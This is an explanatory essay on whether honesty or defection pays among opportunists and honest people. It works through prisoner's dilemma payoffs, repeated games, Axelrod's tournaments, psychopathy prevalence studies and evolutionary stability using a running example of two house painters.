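# Does honesty or defection pay better among psychopaths and among honest people?

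## The question and the games used to study it

People have argued since antiquity over whether honesty benefits the person who practices it. The dispute concerns arrangements that leave everyone better off if all do their part, but that also let each person take the benefit without doing his share. Examples include loans, joint jobs, trade by post and shared fishing grounds. Researchers say that people *cooperate* when they do their part and *defect* when they take the benefit without doing it. How well either course serves a person depends on the people around him, so the debate usually compares two extreme societies, one of honest people, who keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, and one of people who keep their word only when that serves their own ends. Popular versions of the question call the second group psychopaths, but "opportunists" is more exact, since real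 psychopaths differ from them in ways that affect the answer.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, puts the question in a form that allows calculation.

### One job in two towns

Two house painters, strangers who will never meet again, take a job together and promise each other to do it properly. Each works alone in half of the rooms. The owner pays one sum for the whole house, according to how it looks at the end, and the painters split it equally; the owner cannot tell who painted which room. Suppose that each painter's share of the fee is worth 8 points if both have worked properly, 5 if only one has, and 1 if neither has, and that proper work costs a painter 5 points in time and materials while skimping costs him nothing. Subtracting the cost from the fee gives what each man takes home:

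| | Partner paints properly | Partner skimps |
|---|---|---|
| He paints properly | 3 | 0 |
| He skimps | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory. Ridley (1996), in *The Origins of Virtue*, explains it with the same four numbers and traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who formalised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can shorten his sentence by giving evidence against the other. The four payoffs are T, the "temptation" of defecting on a cooperator (here 5); R, the "reward" of mutual cooperation (3); P, the "punishment" of mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating with a defector (0). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many theorists also require that 2R exceed T + S, as 6 exceeds 5 here.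 Otherwise two players who met often could earn more by taking turns cheating each other than by cooperating.

In a town where every painter is honest, the partner paints properly, so a man who does the same earns 3 and a man who skimps earns 5. In a town of opportunists, the partner skimps, since nobody will find him out and he will never need this colleague again. A man who paints properly there earns 0, and one who skimps earns 1. Skimping therefore pays better in both towns. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing his own choice alone. Yet honest painters earn 3 each when they work with each other, compared with 1 each for opportunists who do the same.

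### Four questions in one

Much of the quarrel over whether honesty pays comes from running together four questions that have separate answers.

Which act earns more in a given society is a separate question from which society is better to live in. In a single meeting, defection earns more whoever the neighbours are, scoring 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner and 1 instead of 0 against an opportunist. But an honest town is better to live in, because its people score 3 with each other while opportunists score 1. Ridley gives the example of car theft. If nobody stole cars, everyone would be better off because nobody would need to pay for locks and most of the insurance, but an individual in that trusting world could do better still by stealing one. The benefits of an honest town therefore don't give a selfish man a reason to paint properly, since his careful work does not make his neighbours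 honest. Defenders of opportunism who cite the 5 points overlook that a man can earn them only from an honest partner, and a town of opportunists has none.

*Which type spreads* is a question about mixed populations. Let h be the share of honest painters in a town where partners meet at random. An honest painter then earns 3h on average and an opportunist earns 1 + 4h, so the opportunist earns 1 + h more at every mixture. If apprentices copy whoever earns more, or if higher earners raise more children, opportunists will gradually replace honest painters, and the average income will fall from 3 in a wholly honest town towards 1. An opportunist in a mixed town earns more than an honest painter in a wholly honest one when 1 + 4h is greater than 3, which is true when more than half of the painters in the mixed town are honest.

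The fourth question is *whether the norm survives*. A social norm is a rule that most members of a group follow, expect others to follow, and uphold by approval, disapproval or punishment. The norm and the honest type do not always survive together. If the owner starts to inspect every room and fines a skimper 3 points, skimping yields 2 against an honest partner and −2 against another skimper. Proper work yields more in either case (3 and 0), so even a town with no honest people will paint its houses well. A norm can also lapse in a town of mostly honest people, if they see a few neighbours skimp without penalty and conclude that the agreement no longer binds anyone.

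All of this arithmetic assumes that the painters meet once. Repeated dealings are the main reason why the answer about acts can reverse.

### When the society decides which act pays

Some joint tasks reward honesty among honest people even if they meet only once. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a party of hunters who surround a stag. If one of them leaves his post to catch a passing hare, the stag escapes through the gap. Ridley pairs this with a modern version, the "wolf's dilemma" of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a finger on a button. If nobody presses for ten minutes, each receives $1,000. If somebody presses, that person receives $100 and the others receive nothing.

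Ridley's conclusion that logic leads to disaster here, just as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, is too gloomy, because the better choice in this game depends on what the others will do. A painter with an honest partner gains by skimping, but a person among nineteen others who will certainly hold back loses $900 by pressing. Pressing can be sensible only for someone who fears that somebody else will press. If each of the others holds back with probability q, and a press always secures the $100, then holding back is worth 1,000 × q¹⁹ dollars on average, which is more than $100 only when q is above about 0.89. Holding back therefore pays better than pressing when the others are 90% reliable, but worse when they are 80% reliable. A single prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because defection pays better however reliable the other player is. Much of the disagreement about whether honesty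 pays is about which of these two games ordinary life resembles.

### Honest people need not cooperate with everyone

Honesty means keeping one's word once it is given, and an honest person can still choose whom to give it to. An honest man who refuses a loan to someone who never repaid the last one breaks no promise. Discussions of "a society of honest people" often overlook this and picture *unconditional cooperators*, who do their part whatever others do and whom opportunists can easily exploit. *Conditional cooperators* stop doing their part with people who don't do theirs. The standard example in the theory is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. Ridley distinguishes such retaliators from players who are merely "nice" and "naive".

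For the painters, the difference is that they can refuse to share a job. Suppose a painter who works alone earns 2 points. An honest painter who cannot judge strangers gains by accepting them as partners only if more than two thirds of them are honest (3h > 2). Below that level, he works alone, keeps his record clean and earns 2 points. If he shared a job honestly with a skimper, he would earn nothing.

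Conditional cooperation can come from honesty or from opportunism. An honest person may stop working with a cheat because the cheating has released him from their agreement. An opportunist may work faithfully with a colleague for years because he expects the favour back. An observer might be unable to tell the two apart by their behaviour until breaking a promise became both profitable and safe.

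### Economic man and the psychopath

The opportunist of the theory closely resembles *homo economicus*, the agent in many economic models who cares only for his own gain and calculates well. In *Is Homo Economicus A Sociopath?*, an August 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan compared economic man with the psychiatric criteria for antisocial personality disorder, which he took to be the modern name for sociopathy. A diagnosis requires at least three of seven symptoms. In Caplan's view, one of these, lack of remorse, fits economic man perfectly. Economic man would also break the law, deceive people and endanger them when he gained by it. But he plans ahead, avoids pointless fights, looks after his own safety, and turns up for work if he would otherwise be dismissed. Caplan concluded that economic man is "a model citizen minus remorse" in a society that penalizes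 predation, but qualifies as a sociopath in one that does not.

The legal scholar Lynn Stout judged the purely rational and purely selfish person more harshly. In an Evonomics essay, *How Maximizing Shareholder Value Turns Nice People into Psychopaths*, she called him "a functional psychopath", and according to Ethical Systems' summary of her book *Cultivating Conscience*, she said he had five of the seven symptoms. She concluded that because psychopaths are rare, an economic theory that treats everyone as one describes people badly. Caplan's answer is more useful for the present question because it ties a remorseless man's conduct to the incentives he faces.

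His comparison has a weak point, because antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy are different conditions, as Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026) stress in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*. Many people who meet the criteria for the disorder are not high in psychopathic traits, and a small minority of those with psychopathic traits do not meet the criteria. They define psychopathy as a combination of manipulation and callous disregard for others with a craving for stimulation, poor control of anger, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Economic man shares the manipulation and callousness but not the other traits.

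The difference between the theorist's opportunist and people with high psychopathy scores appears when more than one job is at stake. An opportunist who is offered a year of well-paid joint work on condition that he never skimps will paint every wall with care. A man who is both callous and impulsive may skimp in the first week and lose the contract. His failure would be evidence of the harm impulsiveness does, but it would reveal little about how a patient and remorseless man would have fared. Findings about people with high psychopathy scores are therefore only indirect evidence about the opportunist, though they are more informative when researchers have measured callousness and impulsiveness separately.

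Rationality does not require selfishness, as Boitani (2026) argues in *Homo Economicus, Selfishness, Ethics and Economics*. The painters' payoffs illustrate this. If breaking his word distresses a painter as much as losing more than 2 points would, painting properly is the best choice by his own standards in either town, and he makes no error of reasoning. He still takes home 3 points instead of 5, or 0 instead of 1. Whether honesty *pays*, in the sense of the games above, depends only on what people take home, not on how they feel about it.

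### How common psychopathy is

Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary with the instrument. The best-regarded is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a rater uses an interview and file records to score a person on 20 items, for a total of up to 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. In the studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions, 1.2% of people counted as psychopaths (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.7%). The prevalence was 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires, and 4.5% across all the studies, close to the 4% that Caplan had taken from Martha Stout's popular book *The Sociopath Next Door*.

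Some of the difference may come from the type of sample rather than the instrument. The pooled rate was 1.9% in samples from the general community, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations, though the last figure comes from only three studies. In an analysis that accounted for sample type, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance.

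Community surveys give estimates at the low end. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain* (Coid et al., 2009) reports a rate of 0.6%, using a cutoff of 13 on a short form of the checklist, a threshold that other researchers use for milder, "subclinical" cases. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández et al., 2022) estimates rates of about 0.55% for clinical and 1.65% for subclinical psychopathy, based on a general personality inventory that 682 people had completed. That sample was not random, because students had recruited the participants among their relatives and friends. About 1% is therefore a fair estimate for the general population under the strict definition.

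Any such percentage depends on where researchers draw the line. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025) gave a questionnaire on boldness, meanness and disinhibition to 289 adults recruited to resemble the American population. The scores formed a bell curve, with most people near the middle and no gap between psychopaths and everybody else.

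If 1.2% of painters skimped and the rest were honest, an honest painter would meet a skimper about once in eighty jobs, and his average income would fall from 3 to 2.96. A small group can still do a disproportionate amount of other kinds of harm. Chinchilla and colleagues cite a British study in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years. Opportunists in the theorist's sense may well be much more numerous than psychopaths, since a man with an ordinary temper and capacity for affection can still skimp on a stranger's walls when he is sure nobody will find out.

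## When selfish people keep their word in repeated dealings

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that a selfish man has reason to keep his agreements. His opponent is "the Foole", who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why a man responsible for his own safety and contentment should keep a covenant when breaking it would serve him better. His favourite example is a prize so large that the winner need not fear anyone afterwards, such as a kingdom.

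Hobbes argues that keeping covenants is in a man's own interest. In a war of everyone against everyone, nobody can survive on his own strength, so each man needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant, and so shows that he thinks such breaches reasonable, can join or stay in an alliance only if its members misjudge him. They may well do so, but he could not have relied on it, and Hobbes judges an act by what a man could foresee, not by how it turned out. The same reasoning applies to seizing a kingdom by rebellion. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to take the kingdom from him in the same way.

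Hobbes limits this reply to cases in which the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance. He does not count mutual promises as covenants when neither side has any assurance that the other will perform, so he is not advising anyone to perform first among people they have reason to fear. He also assumes that a breach becomes known, but a Foole who cheats in secret reveals nothing to his confederates.

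### How much future a promise needs

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) asked whether selfish people could cooperate without Hobbes's sovereign to compel them. He reduced the problem to two players who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, recognise each other and remember their past dealings. They cannot bind themselves in advance, walk away, or find out how the other has treated anyone else, so only the prospect of later rounds restrains them.

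After each round, the two players meet again with probability w, the *continuation probability*. The second round takes place with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on. A player who gets one point per round therefore has an expected total of 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) points. When w is 0.9, the pair plays ten rounds on average.

Suppose that a painter's partner works properly until somebody cheats him and skimps on every job with that person from then on. Axelrod calls this strategy *permanent retaliation*. A painter who always works properly with such a partner earns R/(1 − w). One who skimps at once earns T on the first job and P on each later one, or T + wP/(1 − w) in all. Keeping his word is at least as profitable when

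R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), that is, when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the painters' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The formula compares cheating now with cheating one job later. An opportunist who waits gives up 2 points today (T − R). If there is another job, he can earn 5 from a partner who still trusts him instead of 1 from a partner who does not, a gain of 4 (T − P). Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another job is at least one half. If that chance stays the same, so does the calculation on every job, and he never cheats.

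The change at the threshold can be abrupt. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a prisoner's dilemma that also has a threshold of one half. Self-interested players defect in every round below that threshold, but full cooperation becomes possible at exactly one half.

Impatience has the same effect as a short relationship. Axelrod's w reflects both the chance of dealing with someone again and how much a person values later payoffs, since a man who cares little about next month's income has little to lose by ruining it. Suppose a painter has a 90% chance of working with his partner again but values the next job only half as much as the present one. His effective w is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and he will skimp. A more patient man with no more conscience will do his share in the same partnership. In the model, this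 difference in patience corresponds to the difference between the theorist's opportunist and an impulsive psychopath.

The same arithmetic applies to a very large prize, such as the Foole's kingdom. At w = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 30 points. A betrayal that brings X points today, followed by mutual skimping, is worth X + 9. A selfish partner who keeps his word when cheating brings the usual 5 points will therefore cheat if an unusual job offers him more than 21. Repeated dealings protect people against ordinary temptations, but a man's years of good behavior with little at stake don't show whether he would cheat for a fortune.

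Axelrod gives several cases in which people cooperate less when they expect fewer future dealings. When a manufacturer is about to fail, even its best customers start refusing to pay and claiming that the goods were late or defective. In the early United States Congress, about 40% of members left every two years, and observers complained of "falsehood, deceit, treachery". By the 1980s turnover was about 20% or less, and trading favours was well established. Much else changed in Congress over that time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

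Axelrod's most striking case comes from the trenches of the First World War. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and between battles many avoided doing serious harm as long as the enemy did the same. A British officer who took over a French sector learned that the French never fired first but returned two shots for each one they received. By one estimate he cites, such arrangements existed in about a third of the trench tours of British divisions, against the generals' orders. Friendship can hardly explain why the soldiers kept to these arrangements, though the soldiers were not necessarily opportunists.

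### Why a forgiving partner needs a longer future

Permanent retaliation is harsh, because a single lapse or misunderstanding turns a partnership worth 3 points a job into one worth 1. Tit-for-tat copies only the partner's last move, so a cheat can make amends, but an opportunist can exploit that forgiveness.

He does this by alternating between skimping and working properly. He skimps on the first job and earns 5, then works properly on the second while his partner retaliates, and earns 0. His partner, copying him, works properly on the third job, and he skimps again. Each time he skimps, he gains 2 points over honest work (T − R). If the next job takes place, he then loses 3 by making amends (R − S). Alternating is therefore unprofitable only if 3w is at least 2. The general condition is w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which for the painters is w ≥ 2/3.

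Tit-for-tat has to deter both the man who always skimps and the man who alternates, so w must reach the larger of the two thresholds. Axelrod proves that no other plan of cheating needs to be considered, because tit-for-tat remembers only one move, and some repeated sequence of one or two moves therefore always earns the most against it. At w = 0.6, which lies between the thresholds, a painter whose partner plays tit-for-tat earns 7.5 by working properly, 6.5 by always skimping and about 7.8 by alternating, so he does best to alternate, whereas permanent retaliation would have kept him honest.

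### What each strategy earns in three towns

The next table gives the expected earnings of one individual who settles in a town where everybody else follows a single strategy. He keeps the same partner throughout, and w is 0.9, so they do ten jobs together on average. The totals use Axelrod's method. For instance, a tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 0 on the first job and 1 on each of the expected nine jobs after that.

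| Everyone else in town | He always cooperates | He plays tit-for-tat | He always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 50 |

In the town of constant defectors, a newcomer can do no better than defect. Axelrod shows that this is true however likely the players are to meet again, because nobody there will ever reward good conduct. But the price of honesty depends heavily on its kind. The man who paints properly whatever happens loses all 10 points, whereas the man who tries once and then stops loses only one. For someone who suspects that a few of his neighbours might respond, that is a cheap experiment, with 20 points to gain if he is right. (Whether it pays on average depends on how many such neighbours there are.)

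Among tit-for-tat players, a constant defector earns less than half as much as everyone else. He gets 5 points on the first job, but after that both partners skimp and he gets only the low payoff for mutual defection. An opportunist who works this out will do the job properly for as long as the partnership lasts and earn 30 points.

A defector earns 50 points in the town of unconditional cooperators, the highest figure in the table. Repeated dealings don't restrain him there, because he can cheat on each new job without the other man reacting. Long relationships make honesty more profitable than cheating only where people respond to dishonesty. A society of honest people can therefore reward cheating if its members keep trusting whoever cheats them, or honest work if they stop dealing with cheaters.

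The last column shows that a constant defector earns more in a town of tit-for-tat players (14) than in a town of people like himself (10). He should compare the 14 with the 30 he could have earned in the same town, but if he notices only that he is better off than he was at home, he may conclude that cheating honest people has paid.

The protection in the middle row depends entirely on the assumption that he cannot change partners. If he can leave after each job and find another tit-for-tat player who knows nothing about him, he earns 5 points each time, or 50 over ten jobs, the same as he would earn among unconditional cooperators. Axelrod's version of the argument does not cover this case, but Hobbes's does, because in Hobbes a covenant-breaker loses his place in society and not just one colleague. Hobbes's version works only if the next partner hears about the breach, which is much harder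 to arrange in a large group.

### Too many possible outcomes

Tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation are only two ways of playing a repeated game. Such games have a great many equilibria, a result called the *folk theorem* because theorists had long understood it before anyone could claim credit for it. When two players can observe each other's actions and are patient enough, the theorem says that any pair of average payoffs the game can produce can be earned in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can hold him to.

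A painter can always secure at least 1 point a job by skimping. Full cooperation averages 3 points each, which is above that minimum, so the theorem allows it. The theorem also allows much less attractive arrangements. Suppose both painters work properly on every second job, and only the junior partner does on the jobs in between. The senior partner averages 4 points a job and the junior 1.5. If any departure from this routine makes both men skimp on every later job, neither gains by departing from it when w is 0.9. The junior partner knows he is being cheated but puts up with it because 1.5 points is better than the 1 he would get if both skimped.

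The proof relies on threats like those above, which are hard to make credible. If a punishment hurts the person who carries it out, a selfish partner may let the offence pass. James Friedman avoided this problem by having players return to an equilibrium of the single game after any breach. In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, and defecting on a defector requires no sacrifice. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that harsher punishments can also be credible. After a breach, both players hold each other to the minimum for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. If either player shirks, the punishment starts again. Larger groups may need to reward the people who punish, which requires a further condition on the payoffs.

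Constant defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The folk theorem therefore shows that opportunists *can* sustain a cooperative society, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Two towns with the same payoffs, the same w and equally selfish inhabitants may have incomes of 30 and 10, because people in one expect their neighbours to cooperate, people in the other expect them to defect, and both are right. Nobody in the poorer town can do better by cooperating alone, since playing tit-for-tat against constant defectors would earn him 9. For players who choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, the repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the better choice depends on how many others will cooperate.

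### When both partners know which job is the last

Everything so far assumes that another job is always possible. Suppose instead that the two painters know from the start that they will do exactly ten jobs. Both will skimp on the tenth, because there is no later job to lose. Each knows that the other will skimp on the tenth regardless, so good work on the ninth can't earn any reward, and both skimp on that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first. Theorists call this *backward induction*. Two opportunists who reason this way earn 10 points each. They could have earned 30 each if the partnership had no fixed end and lasted ten jobs on average.

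In *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, the economist Sobel (2005) distinguishes two motives that can lead to different behaviour when a relationship ends. People with *instrumental* reciprocity return favours and injuries for future gain. People with *intrinsic* reciprocity want to repay kindness or unkindness even at a loss to themselves. His example is Paul, an executive who loses his job after ten years, destroys vital documents on his last day and sabotages the firm's computer files for months afterwards. Fear of such revenge might have made his employer hesitate to dismiss him, but once he is out, a selfish man gains nothing from revenge unless somebody else rewards him for it. If Paul is merely protecting his prospects, he should be less inclined to take revenge the closer he is to retirement, whereas if he is repaying an injury, his revenge should depend on how fairly the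 firm treated him. An opportunist's honesty also weakens when he has little future gain to protect, so he is easiest to distinguish from an honest colleague in his last job.

Backward induction requires both painters to know the number of jobs, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from this shared certainty makes cooperation possible. People who learn by trial and error may also take a long time to discover what backward induction implies. In Nachbar's (1989) computer simulations of games of fixed length, reported in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before exploitation eventually destroyed it.

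### A useful doubt about the partner

Cooperation can survive a known ending if the players are unsure about each other. Suppose a painter and his partner know they will do only two jobs together. Let q be the chance that the partner is a tit-for-tat player, who will copy the painter's previous move even on the final job. Otherwise the partner is an opportunist, who plans to work properly on the first job and skimp on the second.

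An opportunist who works properly on the first job earns 3 from either kind of partner. If he then skimps on the second job, he earns 5 if his partner is a tit-for-tat player and 1 if not. With q as the probability of a tit-for-tat partner, his expected total is 3 + 5q + (1 − q), or 4 + 4q. If he skimps on both jobs, he earns 5 and then 1, for a total of 6. Working properly on the first job is therefore at least as good when q is one half or more. In general the condition is q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This is the same threshold as for permanent retaliation, because in both cases he gives up 2 points now for a chance to gain 4 on the next job. Under permanent retaliation, that chance was the probability that a next job would take place, whereas here it is the probability that his partner will still be trusting when it does.

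When that condition holds, two opportunists who meet earn 4 points each, instead of the 2 they would earn if each knew the other was an opportunist. They earn more because there are honest people around, and each opportunist mistakes the other for one of them.

Opportunists will work properly at lower values of q when the partnership is longer. With three jobs, they are willing to do so on the first when q is at least 5/12 (about 42%), though some then skimp on the second. Raising the stakes of the later job also lowers the threshold. If the second of two jobs is worth twice as much as the first, the threshold falls from one half to one quarter. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) caution in *Building rational cooperation* that low stakes at the start also make it easier to feign goodwill and exploit it later, so early cooperation is weaker evidence of goodwill. In their model, in which people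 differ in how much they like to cooperate, earnings are highest when the second round's stakes are one and a half to two times the first's.

The general result comes from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). In the paper's main model, only the first player is unsure about the other, and believes there is a small chance that the second can only play tit-for-tat. If the second player is an opportunist, one unprovoked defection will reveal it, and both will then defect until the end. He therefore imitates tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain to make this worthwhile.

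The first player has his own reason to cooperate until his partner first cheats him and to defect from then on. Compared with mutual defection, this strategy gains him 2 points a round if his partner is a true tit-for-tat player and costs him at most 1 point in total if his partner is an opportunist. Over a hundred rounds, even a 1% chance that his partner is a tit-for-tat player is worth 2 points on average, which is more than the 1 point he risks.

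Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. For the painters, their formula implies that with a 10% chance of a tit-for-tat partner, nobody skimps while more than 63 jobs remain, whether the partnership is to last for 100 jobs or 10,000. This result leaves aside equilibria that are worse for the players than some other equilibrium. The limit is loose, so the period of skimping at the end may be much shorter.

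Cooperation can last until near the end even when both players know each other's character. Suppose the first player knows that his partner is an opportunist, but the partner isn't sure that he knows. The partner keeps acting honest in the hope of being believed, and the first player pretends to believe him because he benefits from the pretence too.

What the players suspect about each other matters as much as how strongly they suspect it. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation so much that he would rather cooperate than cheat a cooperating partner. If only one player might be of this kind, cooperation still unravels. The other is known to be an opportunist who will defect in the last round, so even a partner who enjoys mutual cooperation will defect then to avoid being cheated. If both players might be of this kind, cooperation becomes possible but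 not certain. Fudenberg and Maskin show more generally that a theorist can obtain nearly any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing which unusual type the players suspect, however small the suspicion.

The 1982 result therefore explains cooperation among selfish people well only where they have reason to suspect that a partner plays tit-for-tat. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly in the laboratory and judged that it predicted behaviour well. But if everyone knows that everyone else is an opportunist, no one can be mistaken for a reciprocator, and partners whose dealings have a fixed end cheat from the first day. Some people must really be reciprocators for the suspicion to last. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, tries to explain their presence rather than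 assume it, with an evolutionary model in which they live alongside rational opportunists.

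## Which strategies spread in a mixed population

Opportunists who know when their partnership will end cooperate only if some of the people around them really are reciprocators, so the number of reciprocators matters. Evolutionary game theory studies how the number of people following each strategy changes. Each player follows a fixed strategy, without needing to reason about their interests, and strategies that earn more become more common. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) describes two ways this happens: successful individuals have more offspring, or other people imitate them.

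### The tipping point

The standard model is the *replicator equation*. Let x be the share of people who use a strategy, f what they earn on average, and f̄ what the whole population earns on average. Then the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A strategy spreads when its users earn more than the average person and declines when they earn less. The replicator equation, which expresses this rule, describes a very large population in which chance plays no part, as García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*.

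Suppose a town contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, who pair at random, and w is 0.9. Let x be the share of tit-for-tat players. Using the payoffs already worked out for that w, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 from another tit-for-tat player and 9 from a defector, so he averages 30x + 9(1 − x), or 9 + 21x. A defector earns 14 from a tit-for-tat player and 10 from another defector, so he averages 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more when x is greater than 1/17, or about 6%.

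When tit-for-tat players start as 3% of a town, they average 9.6 and defectors average 10.1, so the tit-for-tat players die out. When they start as 10%, they average 11.1 and defectors average 10.4, so the tit-for-tat players take over. The two towns differ only in this starting share, but an opportunist would do better by defecting in the first and by playing tit-for-tat in the second.

The tipping point depends heavily on how long partnerships last. At w = 0.6, half the town must play tit-for-tat for it to spread, but at w = 0.99 about one person in two hundred is enough. Outside incentives also change the tipping point. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) derives a tipping point for a game in which defectors face fines and cooperators can receive rewards. It finds that each increase in the fine lowers the tipping point by much less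 than the one before.

### How reciprocators get started among defectors

The 6% threshold is low, but a town where everybody defects is still below it. A single tit-for-tat player who arrives there earns 9, while his neighbours earn 10.

*The Evolution of Cooperation*, a 1981 article by Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton that preceded Axelrod's book, showed that newcomers who cooperate can do better than the defectors around them if they don't pair up at random. Suppose a few tit-for-tat families settle in a large town of defectors, and each newcomer forms a fraction p of his partnerships within the group. The natives meet newcomers so rarely that they still earn 10. A newcomer averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p exceeds 1/21, so he needs only about one partner in twenty to come from his own group, even if the group is a tiny fraction of the town.

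The kind of honesty also matters. Unconditional cooperators earn nothing from defectors, so a cluster of them would need more than a third of its members' partnerships to be with each other to do better than the native defectors.

A small group of tit-for-tat players can invade a town of defectors, but defectors cannot invade a town of tit-for-tat players by clustering. A defector earns 14 against each tit-for-tat player and only 10 against another defector, so clustering lowers the defectors' earnings. Tit-for-tat players earn 30 against each other.

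Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that kinship might have produced the first clusters of cooperators. Relatives tend to live near each other and inherit the same dispositions, and natural selection already favours some sacrifice for close kin. Once cooperation existed within families, it could spread among unrelated people.

### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Axelrod's interest in tit-for-tat came from two computer tournaments, in which programs sent in by academics and hobbyists played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament attracted 14 entries, and the second had 63 strategies. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both with the highest average score. It never outscored an opponent within a match, because it never defects more often than its partner and so can at best tie. Its average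 was high because it got nearly every partner to cooperate, while more aggressive programs won their matches but scored few points in them.

Axelrod then simulated what would happen if the entries to the second tournament reproduced according to their scores. A program by Paul Harrington had come eighth by taking advantage of exploitable programs, and was the only one of the top fifteen that ever defected first. For about two hundred generations it spread along with the cooperative leaders. But it needed enough exploitable programs to do well, and by then those were disappearing. Its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct.

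A strategy's score depends on which other strategies enter, so Axelrod's tournaments did not show that tit-for-tat is the best one. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more complex relative by Otto Borufsen, which can break a cycle of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners who seem unlikely to reciprocate, won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could well have had a different winner.

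The field also suited tit-for-tat unusually well. Many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat, and players cooperated on 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. It also finished outside the top sixteen in a field of 272 strategies. Most of the leaders there were computer-trained programs that cooperated with each other but exploited weaker players.

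That last result gives some support to the opportunist, but the top exploiters were good cooperators first. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), which draws on a library of more than 180 strategies, reports a similar result for evolving populations. The best invaders are generally cooperative strategies that do not defect first but do retaliate.

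### Why no strategy wins for good

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everybody uses it, natural selection removes any rare alternative. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no strategy without random choices is evolutionarily stable when players are likely enough to meet again. This includes tit-for-tat, even though a lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 14 at w = 0.9 while everyone else earns 30.

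Their argument depends on two rare strategies that appear together. A man who plays *suspicious tit-for-tat* skimps on the first job and then copies his partner's last move. When he works with an ordinary tit-for-tat player, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns cheating each other for as long as they work together. At w = 0.9, the ordinary player earns about 23.7 from him. A man who plays *tit-for-two-tats* retaliates only after two defections in a row, so he overlooks the suspicious man's first offence. The suspicious man then copies his good conduct, and both work properly from the second job on. At the same w, the tit-for-two-tats player earns 27.

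Neither the patient nor the suspicious strategy could have displaced tit-for-tat alone. Tit-for-tat and patient players all earn 30 with each other, but if a few suspicious players keep turning up, the patient strategy earns slightly more than tit-for-tat and starts to replace it. The suspicious players then benefit too, because they earn 32 from every patient partner, more than the 30 each player earns in an honest pair.

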